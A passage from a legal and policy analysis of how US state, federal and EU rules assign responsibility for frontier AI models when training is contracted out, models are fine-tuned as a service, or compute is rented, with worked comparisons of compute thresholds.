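Release duties have other purposes besides preventing harm. A transparency report mainly informs the public, and writing one requires knowledge of the model more than control over it. After the handover in Case 3, a control test would therefore make the client responsible for a report that the contractor is better able to write. Liability law also aims to compensate victims, and a company can pay compensation even if it cannot change the model.

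Two papers support linking duty to ability. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) start *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* from the principle that people can be held responsible for what they control. Microsoft, which sells computing power and AI services, funded their research. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) apply a similar idea to companies that modify other companies' models. Ideally, they would regulate such a company only if its changes are likely to create an unacceptable risk and regulating it would meaningfully reduce that risk. A rule the company had no means of following would fail this test.

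However, a duty can lead a company to acquire the control it lacks. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* describes how outsourcing suppliers remained responsible to their customers for the subcontractors they chose. When suppliers argued that they couldn't control failures at cloud companies, customers pushed back, and suppliers dealt with the risk through backup systems, insurance or higher prices. Similarly, before signing a training contract, an AI client could insist on a right to order repairs. The ability to obtain control may therefore be enough to justify a duty.

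Control may not be enough by itself, either. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's view that a company must have knowledge and control at the same time to be responsible. A contractor that hosts a model can shut it down but may not know that the client's customers are using it to make medical decisions. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each company's knowledge, control, capacity to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. This is fairer than using control alone, but the outcome is harder to predict. After a full handover, the contractor has made most of the contribution and has most of the knowledge, while the client has the control and the capacity to prevent harm.

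One advantage of a control test is that it can apply before any release. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July breach of Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claims are unproven, but they concern a test environment that OpenAI ran, so the case does not depend on whether OpenAI supplied the models to anyone.

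### When several companies share control

Several companies often have some control over the same model. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of participants in the AI supply chain, from compute providers to users, and note that one company can fill several roles. Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody controls the whole chain, so putting every duty on one participant makes that participant liable for things it can neither know about nor control. But if the law divides responsibility too loosely, each company can blame another, creating what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

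The best approach is to assign each duty to the company that has the power to perform it, instead of looking for a single controller. The company that can change the weights would repair dangerous faults, and the company that chooses the users would screen them. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI systems that infer what people think or feel. A company with several roles has the duties of each, and companies that divide control must record who supplies each piece of evidence and each safeguard. This approach suits contract training because the parties can include that record in their existing contract.

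A control test would not remove every gap. Retraining a model after an incident requires both the weights and an account of what went wrong. The contractor may have the weights while the client has the customer complaints, so the law would also need to require them to cooperate.

### When control changes hands

The company that controls a model on the day it becomes available may no longer control it a year later. A transparency report has a due date, so the law can assign responsibility for it to whoever controlled the model on that date. Continuing duties, such as repairing faults, need to pass to whoever takes control of the model.

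Some changes are much harder to notice than a handover. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* gives the example of an update to a base model that introduces new errors into a product built on it, when the product company doesn't know about the change and can't reverse it. A client could therefore be offering a different hosted model from the one it tested and launched a few days earlier.

A company that publishes a model's weights can lose effective control of the model. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center classify AI systems by risk and by whether someone can be held accountable for them, drawing on how medieval English law treated animals. They compare low-risk systems without an owner, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified, to wild foxes, which people tolerated but could hardly control (Harvard Magazine, *Who Is Accountable for the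 Acts of AI Systems?*). If duties depended only on current control, a company could escape them by publishing the weights. A sensible control test would therefore hold the company responsible for the decision to publish, which it made while it still had control.

### When control is hard to see or split by contract

A regulator can read the document that transfers ownership of a model, but control depends on who has the server passwords, who approves changes and whose engineers understand the system. Even companies in the same supply chain may not know who these people are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", the point beyond a company's direct contract partners where it can see little of the chain. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, finds a related problem in EU law, where the organisation that must explain an automated decision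 often lacks the evidence to do so.

Technical records solve only part of this problem. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a legal registry and their own architecture. It would be simpler to presume that the company operating a model controls it unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption would need an exemption for companies that only rent out machines, and it would go further than Ball's draft, which creates none.

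Companies can also use contracts to separate ability from authority. Suppose a contractor hosts a model and promises not to change it without the client's written consent. The contractor is technically able to change the model, but only the client can legally authorize changes, and it has no engineers to make them. Read strictly, Ball's definition would give neither company material control, because it requires both ability and authority. A better reading is that the client can "direct" the system if the contractor must follow its orders and reliably does so. If the contractor ignores those orders, the client has little practical control despite its authority.

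A company may also keep control but pass the responsibility to someone else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management to their users, which can make it less effective when the users lack practical control. But *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that companies can and should use contracts to allocate responsibilities along the supply chain. Both positions are reasonable if the law distinguishes between who owes a public duty and who pays for it. For example, a contract could make a contractor's client pay for repairs without releasing the contractor from a legal duty to carry them out.

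### When the client owns a model that only the contractor can change

Ownership and control are most clearly separate when a client owns the weights but never receives them. Suppose a contractor trains a model and assigns all the rights in it to the client. The client has no servers, so the contractor keeps the only copy, runs it for the client's customers and makes every change. A test based on ownership, like the transfer clause in New York's original RAISE Act, would probably make the client responsible. A test based on control would assign most of the duties to the contractor.

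Control is clearly the better test of who has the duty to respond when a model is being misused. Suppose customers discover on a Saturday that a certain type of request makes the model write working malicious software. The contractor can block these requests or stop the service within minutes, but the client can only telephone the contractor and ask it to act. If only the client has the duty to respond, the public's protection depends on whether the contractor answers. The client could sue later, but that would not stop the attacks that weekend.

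A contractor that controls the model is not responsible for everything, because the client still chooses the customers, the countries and the advertised uses. If the client markets the model to hospitals against the contractor's advice, the client should be responsible for that decision. If the contract requires the client's consent for a repair, and the client refuses because the repair would make the model less useful, the client should be primarily responsible for the delay. If the contract lets the contractor act alone in an emergency, the contractor should fix the fault, because it has both the ability and the authority to do so.

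Small changes to the arrangement can give the client much more control over the model. The client might have a password that stops the service, or it might have a right to receive a full copy of the model within a day and a second company ready to run it. The client would then largely control the model it owns. If the client had only the same interface as its customers, it would have little practical control over the model despite owning it.

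Under current California law, the client's ownership of the model would not matter here. The contractor must publish a transparency report because it trained the model and makes it available to the client's customers, and the client may have to publish one too.

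## Fine-tuning and other changes made as a service

A client that owns a model but can't change it has to buy every change from the company that runs the model. Labs sell the same service to customers that don't own a model, as in Case 2, where a customer uploads data and the lab fine-tunes its own model on that data. This raises the questions of whether a lab releases its base model (the model before the change) by offering to fine-tune it, and whether the changed model is a new model with a new company responsible for it.

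### Whether offering fine-tuning releases the base model

If a lab has never let outsiders use the base model, selling a fine-tuned version of it is a release under the state laws, because the development exception fits such a service poorly.

More often, the lab adds fine-tuning to a base model it already sells. By then it has published a transparency report, and it must publish another only if the addition counts as a substantial modification. The FRONTIER bill, in the text published by Representative Trahan's office, defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight and adding a new feature.

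The examples do not remove the need for a risk assessment, so a lab could argue that a very limited fine-tuning service, such as one that lets customers adjust only the tone of the model's answers, falls outside the definition. The argument is much weaker for a service that accepts any data, because further training can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, access to a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. A fine-tuning customer does not hold the weights but can influence how they change.

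The word "new" limits how often a lab has to report. A lab that has offered fine-tuning since launch, and covered it in its first report, does not enable a new capability each time a customer signs up. It might enable one by adding a second training method. For example, the lab might let customers supply a program that scores the model's attempts, when previously they could only supply example answers for it to imitate. The new method can teach skills that no one has written examples for, so the lab may need to assess the risks again.

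Releasing weights must also be read with the risk condition. A customer might ask for the adapter from its fine-tuning job, which is the small set of numbers added to the base model. The adapter fits the bill's definition of a model weight but is of little use without the base model. Handing it over is unlikely to require an assessment of catastrophic risk, whereas publishing the whole base model almost certainly would.

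The bill leaves the details to the Commerce Department, whose new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria. Large developers would also have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A lab that fine-tunes a model for a defence customer could delay publishing its report if the deployment is confidential for security reasons. It would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the deployment begins, and publish the report once it deploys the model without those restrictions.

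### How California and New York differ from the bill

California requires a report on a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. That phrase is not among the act's twelve defined terms, and New York's amended article follows California here. Both state laws refer to a change in the model, while the federal definition refers to a change in how the developer deploys it.

In the first case, a lab sells access to a model for a year and then publishes the weights unchanged. The federal bill lists this among its examples of a substantial modification. Under the state wording, the lab can argue that it hasn't released a modified version and doesn't have to file a new report, even though it can't undo publication. A regulator could reply that a model people can download is a different version from one they can only query, but that reads "modified" more broadly than its ordinary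 meaning.

In the second case, the lab retrains its model with 40% more computing power and offers it through the same interface. The state wording easily covers this. Unless better performance counts as a new feature, the federal definition fits poorly, because the lab still deploys the model in the same way. The gap may not matter, since the bill also requires a report on a "new" model and the lab would find it hard to deny that the retrained model is new.

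In Case 2, opening a fine-tuning service does not by itself modify the base model, so a lab in California has a good argument that it owes no report at that point. But each customer's job produces a modified version, and the lab owes a report if the modification is substantial. The federal bill requires the check when the service opens, while the state laws seem to require it for each job.

The federal approach is more practical for a lab with 5,000 fine-tuning customers. The lab could decide in advance which data to reject and how to test the results, instead of judging for each customer whether a report is due. The state approach is better for catching an unusual job. If one customer's data teaches the model advanced laboratory methods for handling viruses, the change may be substantial even though the job took only a few hours. Neither wording sets a minimum amount of computing power.

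EU law reaches a similar result, although adding fine-tuning later does not count as another release, because a lab places a model on the market only once. According to the European Commission, the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the model's risks throughout its life, with more thorough checks before key decisions. Opening the model to fine-tuning looks like such a decision.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

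The AI Act recognises that a company can fine-tune an existing model into a new one, but it does not explain when the company becomes the new model's provider. In its guidelines, the Commission considers that a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indication of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

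If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 operations to modify the model stays below it, and one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 becomes a provider. For the trillion-weight model described at the start, which took 1.02 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 3.4 × 10^25.

Most customers use far less compute than this threshold. Suppose a customer has 30,000 legal questions with answers, as in the CoCounsel example, and each pair is 1,000 tokens long. One pass through these 30 million tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^20 operations on the trillion-weight model. The customer would need about 190,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

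It chose a ratio because a ratio treats models of different sizes more equally. Passing the same data through a larger model takes more operations, so under a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, a company could train a trillion-weight model on another 5 trillion tokens but a ten-trillion-weight model on only 500 billion.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold becomes a provider only for its modification. It must document what it changed and publish a summary of the data it added, and its copyright policy needs to cover only that data. It does not have to reconstruct the original lab's training records.

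The limit helps less when the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models, including evaluation. A company can describe its own training data separately from the original lab's, but it can hardly test the modification alone for dangerous capabilities, because those capabilities belong to the whole model.

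### When the modifier does not know the original compute

Labs often keep their training figures secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know how much computing power the original training took, and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead of the ratio. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

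These fallback values can make a company a provider when the ratio would not. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model that took 3 × 10^25, or 17% of the original compute. The company counts as a provider only if the original figure is secret. The gap between the two thresholds grows with the size of the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold based on the ratio is ten times the fallback.

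A customer planning a large modification therefore has a reason to ask for the original figure before signing. If the lab refuses, the customer can estimate the figure with the rule of thumb described at the start, provided it can find the number of weights and training tokens.

The company making the changes also has to estimate how much compute it uses. One method the Commission accepts is to multiply the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve. Suppose 2,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second run for 30 days at 40% of that speed. They perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, which is below the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. After 50 days they would pass it. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the true figure behind an estimate of 3 × 10^24 could be on either side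 of the threshold.

The count can include more than the fine-tuning run. If a company uses a model to write private training data for a model with systemic risk, it must count the operations that produced the data. If it generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. It does not have to count tests of the finished model, or failed experiments whose results it threw away.

### Who modifies the model when the lab runs the job

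In Case 2, the customer provides the data and the lab runs the training. The Commission addresses this only in a footnote, where it says that the answer depends on the circumstances and that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when fine-tuning takes place through an interface.

By that test, the lab is the modifier, because it holds the weights throughout, runs its own training software and can reject the job or delete the result. The Commission's description of a model's life cycle supports this conclusion, since it covers all later development by the provider. The fine-tuned version is then another stage of the lab's own model, and there is no new provider, however much computing power the job takes.

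The customer could still be the modifier, by analogy with contract training. A client that has a model developed can be its provider even though the contractor does the technical work. A customer that selects the data, decides what the model should learn and pays for the result has the model modified in much the same way. The analogy is strongest when the job is so large that the lab would never have run it for itself, and weak for an ordinary job, in which the customer accepts the lab's standard settings and can't see the weights.

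Who counts as the modifier matters even when the job is far below the one-third threshold. If the lab is the modifier, it must keep its documentation up to date and account for the change in its risk assessments. If the customer is the modifier, it has no provider duties below the threshold, and the lab could claim that it isn't responsible for the change either. This is a good reason to treat the lab as the modifier for small jobs, since it can test the changed model before hosting it.

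A customer that downloads published weights and trains them on its own servers is clearly the modifier. The modifier can also change over time. If a lab fine-tunes a model for a bank and then copies the weights to the bank's servers, the lab made the first change, but the bank makes any later ones.

### Adding fine-tuning to the original run under US law

The US laws add the computing power used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run and compare the total with 10^26 operations. They do not use a ratio. The FRONTIER bill's version includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Reinforcement learning is training in which software scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

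Suppose a lab trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 1.2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it for a customer. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model, although the original was not, and the lab becomes a frontier developer. The lab must publish a report if it makes the model available to the customer for use.

The total is counted separately for each model. If ten customers each order a separate job of 1.2 × 10^24 operations on the same base model, the lab has ten models at 9.12 × 10^25 operations each, all below the threshold. If the lab instead applies the jobs one after another to the same weights, the model passes the threshold with the ninth job. A lab near the limit therefore needs to record which version each job started from.

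The bill's definition of "substantial modification" concerns how a company deploys a frontier model, but the clause on computing power uses "other substantial modification" for changes to an earlier model that may not yet be a frontier model. The phrase probably has its ordinary meaning there. A lab might also argue that the word "other" means fine-tuning counts only when it is substantial, but the word "any" makes that hard to accept, and the bill sets no minimum.

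### Whether a small change makes the customer a frontier developer

Counting all of a model's training toward the threshold also affects companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a hospital downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, fine-tunes it on medical notes with 10^21 more, and offers the result to other hospitals. The modified model is above the threshold, and because fine-tuning is a kind of training, the hospital has arguably trained a frontier model and owes a transparency report.

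The California definition gives the hospital a good defence, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and the hospital used a tiny fraction of that. The federal wording protects the hospital less. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the bill's specifications, and those specifications include the original run. Read literally, the definition could count the whole 2 × 10^26 operations as the hospital's.

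That reading would have severe effects, because the bill penalizes frontier developers of any size up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency rules, with each day counting separately. It could also affect many companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Legislators who chose a threshold of 10^26 operations to reach a handful of labs probably didn't mean to include everyone who adjusts one of those labs' models.

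On a narrower reading, a company must count only the training it carried out or ordered. This protects the hospital but leaves the same gap as when two companies divide the training. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second downloaded it and added 8 × 10^25, neither would be the model's frontier developer, even though the total is well above the limit. The EU ratio would make the second company a provider, because its addition equals 89% of the original.

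Legislators could solve both problems by counting inherited training only when a company's own modification exceeds a set share of that training. Until they do, the better reading is that the hospital is not a frontier developer. The company that nearly doubled the training has a much weaker claim to the same treatment, particularly under the federal wording.

In Case 2, the customer has an additional argument that it is not a frontier developer, because the lab runs the training. The customer has ordered a change to an existing model, which is much weaker grounds for saying that it initiated the training than ordering a whole model would be. The lab remains the frontier developer. If the customer offers the fine-tuned model to its own users, as Harvey does, it makes a frontier model available but owes no report under the state laws, because that duty falls on frontier developers.

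### Lines at 15% and 25%

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the computing power used to train the model, whether in one job or several together. They wrote for Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required reports on models above 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the proposal could work just as well in the state laws.

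The figure comes from data that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 on Chinchilla, a language model. In such data, a model's prediction error falls slowly, roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation in the error was about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a 2% improvement to be confident it was real. This requires multiplying the compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. They rounded the 14.4% increase up to 15%.

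Under this rule, the example model would stay below the threshold. Its fine-tuning took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 13.3% of the original 9 × 10^25, so only the original run would count. A second fine-tuning job of 2 × 10^24 operations would bring the share to 15.6%, and all the fine-tuning would then count, for a total of 1.04 × 10^26.

The 15% line is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is merely called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and much of it is done to make a model follow instructions or behave safely. Pistillo and Villalobos also argue that the line would spare small organisations, since reaching it would take $15 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

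For models near 10^26 operations, though, the exemption changes the result only if the original training run used between about 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26. A smaller model would need fine-tuning above 15% to reach the threshold. Compute estimates are also usually less precise than the 15% cutoff requires. If a lab's figure for the original run is off by 30% and the reported share is 13.3%, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 19%.

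The derivation is also weak because it shows how much general pre-training is needed to measurably improve text prediction, whereas fine-tuning uses data selected for a particular purpose. The same amount of fine-tuning can affect what the model can do much more or much less than pre-training would.

The 2025 export rule set a different threshold for models that someone derives from published weights and then keeps private. It controlled such a model only if the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that users of open models may need to do some additional training for beneficial purposes. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

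The wording is unclear about what the 25% is a share of. Technical Note 2 (which is separate from the entry's Note 2) defines operations as those used for pre-training and all later training, which suggests that the share is of the combined total. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, also refers to the "total". If the original model took C operations to train and the additional training took x, then x is more than a quarter of C + x exactly when it is more than a third of C. On this reading, the US percentage sets the same threshold as the EU ratio.

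The fixed amount still made the two rules different for smaller models. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the EU threshold is 10^25, but the export rule's threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 because the higher figure applied. The two thresholds are the same when the original took 7.5 × 10^25 operations or more.

### How the cut-offs compare

The following table applies each rule to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 1.2 × 10^25. In the EU rows, the customer is the modifier. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of California's SB 53, would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the original model took more than 10^26 operations.

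| Rule | Cut-off for the change | Line for this model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and the FRONTIER bill | None; the total must exceed 10^26 | 10^25 | Frontier model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million, on a model already covered | Not applicable | Not covered |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | Over a third of the original | 3 × 10^25 | No new provider |
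| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | Over a third of 10^25, for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | Customer becomes a provider |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Over 15% of the original | 1.35 × 10^25 | Fine-tuning does not count |
| 2025 export rule, published original | Over 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%, whichever is higher | 3 × 10^25, or 2.5 × 10^25 if the share is of the original | Not controlled |

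The US total determines whether a model is large enough to regulate at all, while the EU ratio determines whether another company also becomes responsible for a model the Act already covers. It is reasonable for the EU to require a larger change, because the original provider keeps its duties when a change falls below the ratio, whereas under the US laws a model below the threshold has no frontier developer.

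### Cheap changes with large effects

All these numbers are based on computing power as a measure of how much a model has changed, and that measure can be badly wrong for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that a training method called UL2R can drastically improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of the computing power used for pre-training.

More recent results support the same conclusion. In 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised its V3 base model's score on a US mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. By the company's figures, this took less than 4% of the chip-hours used to train the base model. The same year, a group led by Stanford researchers fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples, which raised its score on the same competition from 27% to 50%. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes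 on 16 chips, or less than a thousandth of one percent of the computing power used to train the original model. Both changes would fall below every percentage in the table.

These results are limited evidence because the competition has only 30 questions and a gain in mathematics does not imply a gain in every field. Fine-tuning may also draw out abilities that the base model already had, which the original developer could have found through more thorough testing. But a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk needs to know what people can do with the changed model, and it matters little whether the ability was new or hidden. A single narrow skill, such as designing a pathogen, can also be enough to create that risk.

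Compute fails more clearly as a measure of danger when a company removes safeguards, because this can make a model more dangerous without improving its abilities. Compute can also overstate the danger. A company could become a provider in the EU by using 40% of the original computing power to teach a model twenty more languages, even if this didn't make the model more dangerous.

Distillation is another difficulty. In the Stanford example, the worked answers came from a stronger Google model, so the small model benefited from training that Google had done. The European Commission does not count the computing power used to train the stronger model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule would have counted it if more than 10% of the new model's training operations used private data from a single unpublished model.

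In the table's example, fine-tuning is 11.8% of total training. If all the fine-tuning data came from one private model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the total under the export rule would rise from 1.02 × 10^26 to more than 3 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest accounting for up to about a tenfold saving in training compute when a company builds one model from another. Either approach would cover more of these models, but a company may not know how much training went into a model it can only query.

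Despite these problems, computing power has practical advantages as a measure. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against chip records. Capability tests are harder to standardise, and a company usually gets the results only after it has modified the model. Fine-tuning is also so common that a duty to report every small job would overwhelm regulators with paperwork.

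A compute threshold is best used to catch large changes automatically, without treating every smaller change as safe. The EU guidelines leave room for this, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The Commission could apply that test to a modification that uses little compute but removes a model's safeguards, although a company that stayed far below the threshold could reasonably complain that it had no warning. The FRONTIER bill avoids this problem by defining a substantial modification as one that requires a new risk assessment, but until the criteria exist, the developer would largely decide for itself whether a change requires one.

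When customers fine-tune a model through the lab's interface, the lab can make up for much of what the numbers don't measure by screening the customers' data, testing the changed model for dangerous abilities and refusing to host it if it fails. The lab can't do any of this when customers fine-tune published weights on their own machines, so before publishing the weights it has to consider what cheap fine-tuning could do.

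## Renting out compute for someone else's training run

A company that only rents out machines, as in Case 1, can do much less to inspect the data or test the result than a lab that fine-tunes its own model for customers, because the customer controls the data, the software and the weights. Legislators did not write the laws on release with such a company in mind, and those who wanted to regulate compute providers proposed separate duties for them.

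### Why renting out machines is not a release

A compute provider does not deploy a frontier model under the state laws, because it has no model of its own to make available. Its customer brings the data and code and decides what happens to the weights.

The lab could read, change and copy the weights throughout the run, so downloading the finished weights from the provider's storage gives it nothing it didn't already have, even though the download looks a little like a delivery.

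Even if a court disagreed, the provider would owe a transparency report only if it were a frontier developer. The provider's chips perform every operation, but in ordinary language the company that trains a model is the one that chooses the data, writes the code and runs it. If supplying the chips counted as training, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each be a large frontier developer of every frontier model a customer trained on its machines, since each earns far more than $500 million a year. Each would then have the strange duty of applying a catastrophic risk framework to models it had no right to examine.

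Under the EU AI Act, renting out compute also doesn't make a company the model's provider, because the company has neither developed the model nor had it developed, and it doesn't supply the model under its own name. Provider duties don't apply to a company that runs a model repository for much the same reason.

### Selling the customer's finished model

The large cloud companies also run catalogues of ready-made models, including some trained by other companies. This is a different business from renting out machines. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an infrastructure-as-a-service customer can run software "that is not predefined". A catalogue customer gets a model that someone else has already chosen and set up. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) likewise excludes sellers of pre-configured models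 from its definition of a compute provider.

A lab may train a frontier model on rented machines and then let the compute provider list it. The provider's customers send requests through its interface and pay it for access. The provider is then deploying the model in the ordinary sense of the state definition, because it makes a frontier model available to third parties for use. But the duty to publish a report falls on frontier developers, and listing a model doesn't make the provider one.

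The lab is therefore responsible for the report, because it made the model available by letting the provider sell access. If the catalogue opens to a few customers in March and the lab launches its own service in May, the report is due in March. A lab that lets its cloud partner choose the launch date could miss the deadline without knowing it.

In the EU, offering a model through a cloud computing service is one of the European Commission's examples of placing it on the market, so listing it in the cloud company's catalogue may be the first supply. If the model carries the lab's name, the lab is the provider under the Act. If the cloud company ordered the model and sells it under its own brand, the cloud company is the provider, as any other client would be. The rules are less clear if the lab has excluded the EU and the cloud company lists the model there anyway. The Commission's rule for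 ignored exclusions concerns companies that build the model into a system, but here the cloud company sells the model by itself. A regulator would probably extend the rule to cover this, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the model in the EU.

With a catalogue, the cloud company also accepts the customers, sets some of their terms and can cut them off, which it can't do when it only rents out machines. Under a control test, it would therefore have to screen those customers.

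### When the provider's engineers direct the training

Cloud companies that rent out compute usually replace failed chips, keep the network running and help customers use the hardware efficiently, but this work doesn't determine what the model learns. The Commerce Department's 2024 definition of infrastructure also covers "managed" products, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance.

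Technical help can become contract training. If the provider's engineers select the data, write the training program and decide when to stop, the provider has trained the model, and the deal falls under Case 3 or Case 4. Engineers who speed up the lab's code on the lab's instructions are closer to ordinary support staff. The state laws set no minimum share of the work, so a sensible test is whether the provider's staff made the decisions that shaped the model or carried out the lab's decisions.

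One of the examples in the 2024 proposal supports this distinction. Company A agrees to train a model for a foreign company B, using equipment in a building that company C owns. Company A has to report the training run, not company C.

A provider that directs the training of a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, and probably a large one, given the size of most cloud companies. It would have to report critical safety incidents and include the model in its safety framework. If it also sold the model through its catalogue, it would have to produce its own transparency report. That duty applies only to a company that both trained the model and makes it available.

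### The compute duties in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated compute providers without treating them as developers. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that June (*SB 1047*, 2024), the bill would have put duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". It defined this as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second.

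The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator needed written procedures to:

- identify the customer and its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses it used, with the time of each access
- keep these records for seven years and hand them over on request to the attorney general or a new state office
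- be able to shut down any resources that the customer was using to train a covered model

The last item required the operator to have an off switch, but the committee's summary mentions no event that would have required its use. A court could order a full shutdown at the attorney general's request, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Operators also had to publish a uniform price list, a competition rule that had little to do with safety.

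The capacity threshold was oddly high. A cluster at the minimum size, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 30,000 chips in the opening example could train a frontier model in a little over three months, but if each chip peaks at 10^15 operations a second, their combined peak is only 3 × 10^19, which is below the threshold. Their operator could have rented them out for a covered training run without taking on any of these duties.

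Developers, by contrast, had to assess a model's risks before using it or making it available for commercial or public use. Legislators wrote a separate rule for compute providers rather than stretching "making available" to include renting out machines. The separate rule fits providers better because they know their customers and can shut down the machines before the model exists, but have no test results to publish. SB 53, the successor that did become law in California, has no equivalent duties for compute providers.

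### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a similar federal rule with two main parts. The first, based on Executive Order 13984, would have required US compute providers to identify their foreign customers. President Trump signed that order in 2021 because foreign hackers were using American cloud services. The second, based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained certain large models.

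The provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify its identity before opening an account. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign companies that resold US computing power would have had to run the same checks. An account would have been exempt if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned 25% or more of the customer or had substantial control over it, so a Californian start-up that was 30% owned by a Japanese investor would not have been exempt.

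The reporting duty applied to any "covered transaction", meaning one "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that resulted or could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. An ordinary deal could become covered if the plans changed. The provider had 15 days to report who the customer was, how many operations the run would take, when it would start and end, and how the weights would be secured.

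The definition was much wider than any definition of release. A "transaction" included even a proposed deal, so the duty could arise before training started. In one example, a US company makes part of its investment in a foreign company in computing credits, with reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. The transaction is covered even though nobody has supplied a model yet.

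Two of the four examples concern contract training, in which a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. They don't fit the operative text well, because the duty to report applied to companies that offer infrastructure on which customers can run their own software. A contractor that delivers only finished weights doesn't offer that. It could have argued that it was party to a covered transaction but not the kind of company that had to report one, although the example about company C's building is plainly written on the assumption that the contractor reports.

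The proposal also did not set the most important number. A model had to have at least tens of billions of weights and pose, or be easily modified to pose, a serious risk, but the technical conditions were left for later, separate rules. In Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024), Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, pointed out that providers would need a definition they could apply before a training run began.

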